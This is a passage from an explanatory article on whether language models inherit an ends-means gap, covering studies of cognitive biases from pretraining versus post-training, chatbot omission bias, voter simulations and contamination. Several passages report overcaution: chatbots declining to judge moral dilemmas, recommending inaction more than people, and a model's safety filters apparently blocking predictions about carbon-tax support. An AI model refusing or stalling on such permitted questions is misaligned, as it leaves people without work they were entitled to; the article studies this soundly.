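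A model could also show a gap by combining the views of writers who don't have one. This is an inference from how next-token prediction works, and none of the experiments described below tests it directly. Suppose all the training text about climate policy came from the first section's 100 voters, who all want lower emissions but each accept only one policy: a carbon tax (34 voters), a standard (33) or subsidies (33). A base model that predicted them perfectly would express support for lower emissions every time, but for each policy only about a third of the time. If researchers recorded only its most likely answer to each question, they would find support for lower emissions and opposition to all three policies, a combination none of the writers held.

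This kind of gap should disappear if the model answers every question in one conversation. Once it has rejected the standard, its answers match only the 34 writers who accept the tax and the 33 who accept subsidies, so it should accept the tax 51% of the time. Once it has rejected subsidies too, its answers match only the 34 who accept the tax, so it should always accept the tax. A model that imitates people who reject every policy would still reject it.

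The amount people write also matters. If a tax has as many supporters as opponents, but the opponents write three times as much about it, only 25% of the text will favour the tax. A base model could then show a larger gap than the public does.

A model could also pick up the gap from the people who rate its answers in post-training. Raters may have an ends-means gap and prefer answers that reflect it. Or they may like an enthusiastic answer about a goal and a cautious answer about a policy because each sounds sensible on its own. A rater who sees only one of the answers can't notice that they conflict, just as people who saw only one music dictionary couldn't tell whether 10,000 entries was a lot.

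Finally, developers may train a model to refuse certain requests or to avoid taking sides. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* reports that ChatGPT and Sonnet sometimes declined to judge a moral dilemma on the grounds that, as AIs, they had no moral preferences, and the researchers then asked them again to pick an option. A model that endorses clean air but declines to endorse a tax can look like a person who wants the outcome and dislikes the means. But if the model declines because its developer trained it to, it will still decline when the tax is cut to zero.

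| Source of the gap | Does the base model have it? | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating writers who have the gap | Yes | Removing their text |
| Blending writers who don't | Yes | Asking about every policy in one conversation |
| Raters' preferences | No, or less of it | Showing raters both answers together |
| Trained refusal | No | Leaving out the refusal training |

### Swapping the instruction data

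In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested whether models get cognitive biases from pretraining or from instruction tuning. They measured 32 biases, including status quo bias and hyperbolic discounting, which earlier sections described in people.

Thirty of the biases came from Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2025), who generated 30,000 tests for *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*. Each test compares a neutral question with a version designed to trigger the bias. In one test, a manager decides how much testing equipment to use for a new procedure. The second version first asks whether the manager intends to use more than 74%, to see whether this number pulls the answer upwards. In simplified form, the score is

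score = k(a₁ − a₂)/max(a₁, a₂)

Here a₁ is the answer to the neutral question, a₂ is the answer to the other version, and k is 1 or −1, whichever makes the score positive when the model shows the expected bias. If a model answers 50% to the neutral question and 70% to the other version, its score is 20/70, or about 0.29.

Itzhak and colleagues needed base models whose training data was public and which developed different biases after instruction tuning. They chose OLMo-7B and T5-11B, which have about 7 and 11 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Their respective developers had tuned OLMo on Tulu-2, a set of conversations between users and an assistant, and T5 on Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks in a single-question format.

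The researchers trained 12 models, three for each of the four combinations of base model and dataset. Within each combination, they changed only the random seed, which affects things like the order of the examples. Models tuned on the same data should have similar biases if the instruction data creates them, while models with the same base should have similar biases if pretraining does.

To compare the models, the researchers put each one's 32 scores in a list, called its *bias vector*, and measured the distances between these vectors. They then calculated how well different groupings fitted, using the *silhouette score*. For a single model this is

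s = (b − a)/max(a, b)

where a is its average distance from the other models in its group and b its average distance from the models in the other group. A score near 1 means that the groups are tight and far apart, and a score near 0 means that they overlap.

| Comparison | Grouped by base model | Grouped by instruction data | Grouped at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo and T5, one score per bias | 0.104 | 0.028 | 0.014 |
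| OLMo and T5, one score per scenario | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.006 |
| Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, one score per scenario | 0.096 | 0.014 | −0.001 |

The last row covers six models that other teams had tuned on Tulu-2 or on ShareGPT, a set of chatbot conversations. In all three comparisons, the base model predicts the pattern of biases better than the instruction data does. The researchers also used an algorithm to sort the OLMo and T5 models into two groups by their scenario scores alone. The groups matched the base models with two exceptions.

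Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining. But even 0.104 is a low silhouette score. On average, models with different bases were only about 12% further apart than models with the same base. The difference for instruction data was 4%. So pretraining mattered more than instruction data, but much of the variation between models came from neither.

The scores for particular biases are also less tidy than the conclusion suggests. The table gives averages over the three seeds.

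| Bias | OLMo on Tulu-2 | OLMo on Flan | T5 on Tulu-2 | T5 on Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Status quo bias | −0.23 | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.19 |
| Hyperbolic discounting | 0.00 | −0.06 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The framing effect, a change of answer when only the wording changes, depended on the base model. Loss aversion, giving losses more weight than equal gains, depended on the instruction data. Status quo bias followed neither and varied greatly by chance. With OLMo fine-tuned on Tulu-2, the three random seeds gave scores of −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27. The hyperbolic discounting scores were too small to distinguish from zero by the researchers' threshold.

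Even the framing result may depend on how the researchers tuned the models. To save computing power, they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The developers' own versions of OLMo and T5, which were fully tuned, had framing scores of 0.35 and 0.44. The large difference between the two base models under LoRA is therefore absent in the fully tuned versions.

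Biases like these could contribute to an ends-means gap. A loss-averse model might give the cost of a carbon tax more weight than an equal benefit, and a model with status quo bias might oppose any new policy. But none of the 32 tests is described as covering both an outcome and a means to it, so the study doesn't show that models inherit the gap.

The experiment also can't isolate the effect of the pretraining text, because OLMo and T5 differ in design and size too. Itzhak and colleagues thought that pretraining the same model on different texts would cost too much. The models are also small and old. Flan and Tulu-2 consist of example responses, so the experiment gives little evidence about what a model learns from ratings.

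### An omission bias that chat training may add

Omission bias, a preference for not acting, may lead someone to reject a means while wanting its result. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that chatbots had a stronger omission bias than people, and traced the bias to post-training.

*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes four studies. In the first, four language models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct) and 285 Americans judged 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide. The models were more likely than people to recommend doing nothing, whether or not acting would break a moral rule. Unlike people, the models also tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice.

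The same participants and models judged nine problems that set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought. The models recommended personal sacrifice more often than people did. The burden (C in the first section) seemed to have less effect on the models' answers than on people's, while an objection to acting (S) seemed to have more. The study didn't test whether the same is true of policies, but if it is, a model might be more willing than a voter to accept an expensive carbon tax and less willing to require a vaccine with deadly side effects.

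Cheung and colleagues repeated the comparison with 474 new participants and reworded dilemmas, then with everyday problems from a Reddit forum. The models showed both biases each time, but people showed neither in the Reddit dilemmas.

The last study looked for the source of the biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the chat version, and Centaur, which other researchers had made by tuning Llama on about 10 million human answers from 160 psychology experiments. Only the chat version had strong omission and yes–no biases. Maier told Dolan that training the model on what the company and its users considered good behaviour had "induced the biases".

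The base model's result is evidence against simple imitation, since the model was trained on an enormous amount of human writing. Centaur's result seems even stronger evidence, because Centaur was trained directly on people's answers. But people showed little omission bias in some of these dilemmas, so there may have been little to imitate.

Models might also exaggerate the human biases they imitate. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* found that GPT-4o and other models judged people's competence from their faces, as humans do, but with a stronger bias. The researchers suggest that models generally amplify the biases in their training data. That could explain why chatbots have more omission bias than people. It wouldn't explain why the Llama base model didn't have it, unless the exaggeration happens in post-training.

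*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured omission bias with 218 dilemmas, each in two versions. In one dilemma, a badly injured deer is suffering. In the first version, a friend will kill it only if you ask, and in the second, the friend will kill it unless you object. A model that says "no" to acting in both versions leaves the deer alive in the first and dead in the second, so it seems to prefer doing nothing, whatever the result. The table shows how often models in three families gave this pair of answers.

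| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 55% (12B) | 30% (27B) |
| Llama 3.1 | 49% (8B) | 11% (70B) |
| Qwen3.5 | 27% (9B) | 17% (27B) |

GPT-4o-mini did so in 45% of dilemmas and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 6%. Gemini also chose to act in both versions of 23% of the dilemmas. All eight models had gone through post-training, so post-training doesn't give every model the same amount of omission bias.

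These percentages probably overstate the bias in ordinary dilemmas. Lee and colleagues selected cases on which different moral theories disagreed, and the models averaged 30% on these but about 17% on a random sample. In both versions, "no" meant doing nothing, so a model that tends to say "no" would appear to have omission bias. Cheung and colleagues found this tendency in chatbots.

Prompting models to consider moral principles before answering reduced omission bias, but the models then sometimes chose to act in both versions, which is just as inconsistent.

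### How both findings can be right

Itzhak and colleagues say that biases come mainly from pretraining, and Cheung and colleagues say that post-training induces them. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because Cheung and colleagues compared a model before and after post-training, while Itzhak and colleagues compared tuned models with one another.

Suppose two base models both score 0 on some bias, and after tuning one scores 0.5 and the other 0.1, regardless of the instruction data. Comparing the models before and after tuning would correctly show that tuning produced the bias, and comparing the two tuned models would correctly show that its size depends on the base model.

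Some results from Itzhak and colleagues suggest that pretraining can give a model a bias that barely shows until the model is tuned. They measured *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, not by whether it follows. On valid arguments, the OLMo and T5 base models scored 0.04 and −0.03, and after their original tuning they scored −0.32 and 0.50. When the researchers retrained the models on either of the two tuning datasets, OLMo's average stayed negative and T5's stayed positive. The researchers call this kind of hidden tendency *latent bias*. In their account, pretraining creates it and tuning affects how much of it appears in a model's answers.

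Base models might instead look unbiased because they are bad at answering questions. On MMLU, an exam with four options per question, the OLMo and T5 base models scored 28.6% and 23.0%, when guessing would score 25%. A model that guesses will usually have a bias score near zero. This is less of a problem for Cheung and colleagues, who used the more capable Llama 3.1. Even so, to make the comparison fair, researchers should first check that the base model can answer easy questions in the same format, perhaps after a few worked examples.

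The kinds of post-training also differ. Flan and Tulu-2 use examples, while Maier's explanation concerns people's ratings of a chatbot's answers. Ratings might create biases that examples don't.

Comparing a base model with its chat version can't separate the influence of raters from trained refusal either. Raters who dislike reckless advice and a developer who trains a model to avoid causing harm would both make the model more likely to recommend doing nothing. To separate these effects, researchers would need versions of the same model, each trained in only one of these ways.

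### Predicting a gap without having one

A language model can learn that people want lower emissions but oppose fuel taxes and still not oppose those taxes in its own answers, just as a pollster can report the opposition without sharing it. Researchers who ask a model to play a voter, or to predict what voters will say, are partly testing what it has learned about people's opinions.

In a 125-country survey by Andre and colleagues, 69% of people said they would give 1% of their income to fight climate change, but people guessed that only 43% would. Powdthavee and Geiger (2026) used this survey in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*. They gave four models facts about each country, including how many people were willing to give, and asked the models to predict what people there would guess about others' willingness.

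Claude 3.5 Haiku's predictions were off by about 5 percentage points on average, which made them about as accurate as those of a statistical model fitted to the survey. Gemini 2.5 Flash's predictions were off by about 15 points. Claude was given the true level of support and still predicted that people would underestimate it, so it could describe a human error without making it.

The survey results may also have been in the models' training data. To check, Powdthavee and Geiger swapped the countries' names and left the other facts in place. Errors changed by less than 1 point, so the models weren't just reproducing a memorized number for each country. But when Claude was given only a country's name, its error was less than 8 points, so it had some relevant information before it was given any data.

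The models then predicted how Americans would perceive public support for climate policies, including a carbon tax. Gemini made no predictions, and the researchers think safety filters probably blocked its answers. It had answered questions about general willingness to help, so a careless reader might conclude that it recognises support for the goal but not for the policies.

Separating a model's knowledge from its preferences is even harder when it plays a voter. In *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making*, Yan, Dai and Nie (2025) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 vote on behalf of communities in Chicago and Houston on 27 proposals that combined different bus fares, sales taxes and driver fees. The language models were more averse to taxes than a standard transport model that calculated which proposals would benefit residents most. That resembles a human gap, but the language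 models may simply have been predicting the votes of residents who dislike taxes.

A language model that plays people doesn't always keep their reluctance about a policy. *From Survey Personas to LLM Agents* (Torkayesh, Offermann and colleagues, 2026) describes another simulation, in which GPT-4o mini played 514 Germans who had answered a survey about phasing out new combustion-engine cars. Each simulated person started with the real person's answer on a six-point scale and reconsidered it over 16 rounds. Many moved from the middle of the scale towards the strongest support. The prompts included how many others supported the policy, so some of this shift may be conformity.

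In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026) examined how well models reproduce the differences between people. They used policy choices made by 1,991 Chilean, 843 French and 434 Brazilian adults. They described each person to models from the Qwen, Gemma and Ministral families and had the models choose between the same pairs of proposals.

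The simulated people were far too similar to one another. When the researchers mapped people by their choices, the simulated people showed only 0.4% to 10.5% as much variance as the real ones. In the main Chilean comparison, the models agreed with the person they were simulating 51% to 57% of the time, while chance would give 50%. Reversing the order of two proposals changed 12% to 31% of the choices.

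One would expect this if a model mostly blends many people's answers, even when told to answer as one of them. In the example of 100 voters, such a model would give nearly every simulated voter the majority answer to each question. Nearly all of them would then want lower emissions and reject all three policies, although each real voter accepts one. But the study doesn't establish that blending in pretraining causes the similarity. All the models had been instruction-tuned, which may also make their answers more alike.

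### Reciting published experiments

Ye and colleagues define *data contamination* as exposure to test items during training, which can lead a model to reproduce memorised patterns. The experiments on human gaps are old and widely discussed, so a model's training text may contain the questions, people's answers and the psychologists' explanations.

A model given Campbell and Kay's climate forecast followed by a call for regulation might expect less warming because its training text includes the finding that Republicans did. Such contamination can also hide a gap. A model trained on discussions of the vaccine problem as a test of omission bias could give the answer psychologists consider rational while still favouring inaction in dilemmas that weren't in its training text.

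New questions help separate the two. If a model shows a gap only in the original wording, it is probably reciting. If the gap also appears with an unfamiliar problem, recitation is a weaker explanation, though the model may still be applying a general description of how people behave.

Copying published results from the training text doesn't easily explain what Cheung and colleagues found. Their first study adapted some dilemmas from earlier research, but a model that copied the human results should favour inaction about as much as people do, and the models favoured it more. The biases also appeared in dilemmas from Reddit. Those posts may also be in the training text, but the forum's readers judge who behaved badly and don't report experimental results.

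Contamination is less of a concern in the study by Itzhak and colleagues, because T5 is older than the 30,000 generated tests. OLMo's training data is also public, so researchers can search it for descriptions of a particular experiment, which nobody outside the company can do with most commercial models.

### An experiment that could separate the routes

None of these studies changed models' training data and then asked both base and post-trained models about ends and means. An experiment that did this could use an invented problem, which would also rule out recitation of memorized answers.

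Suppose a fictional town has a polluted lake that could be cleaned with a tax, a fertiliser ban or a treatment plant. Researchers could write documents in the voices of 99 invented residents and add them to a model's pretraining text. One version would describe residents with an ends-means gap, and another would describe residents who each accept a different remedy.

| Invented residents | Gap version | Mixed version |
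|---|---|---|
| Want a clean lake | 99 | 99 |
| Accept all three remedies | 33 | 0 |
| Accept exactly one remedy | 0 | 99 (33 for each) |
| Accept no remedy | 66 | 0 |
| Total in favour of each remedy | 33 | 33 |

A base model trained on either version should accept each remedy a third of the time when asked about it in a separate conversation, so separate conversations can't distinguish imitation from blending. But after rejecting the tax and the ban in the same conversation, a model trained on the gap version should also reject the treatment plant, while one trained on the mixed version should accept it.

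A third version, in which all 99 residents accept every remedy, would serve as a baseline. If a model trained on this version still showed a gap, the gap would have to come from the rest of the pretraining text or from post-training.

The researchers would then make four models from each version of the text: the base model, one tuned on example answers, one also trained on human ratings, and one tuned on examples and trained to avoid political positions. Three versions and three random seeds would give 36 models. All would answer the same questions, with the cost and effectiveness of each remedy varied at random. If a gap appeared only in the models trained to avoid political positions, and stayed the same when a remedy was free and certain to work, refusal would be the likely cause.

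The researchers would also need to vary the format, and they shouldn't count a gap that appears with only one set of labels. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that changing the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' moral judgments.

Only the nine base models (three versions of the text with three seeds each) would need pretraining, but that would still be very expensive if they were large. It would be cheaper to continue pretraining an open base model such as OLMo on the invented documents, then apply the different kinds of post-training. The model would keep whatever it had already learned about taxes and bans, but the baseline version would show how much that mattered. Small models may not be a good guide to large ones. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, the 8B Llama model had more than four times as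 much omission bias as the 70B one, so the experiment should include at least two sizes.
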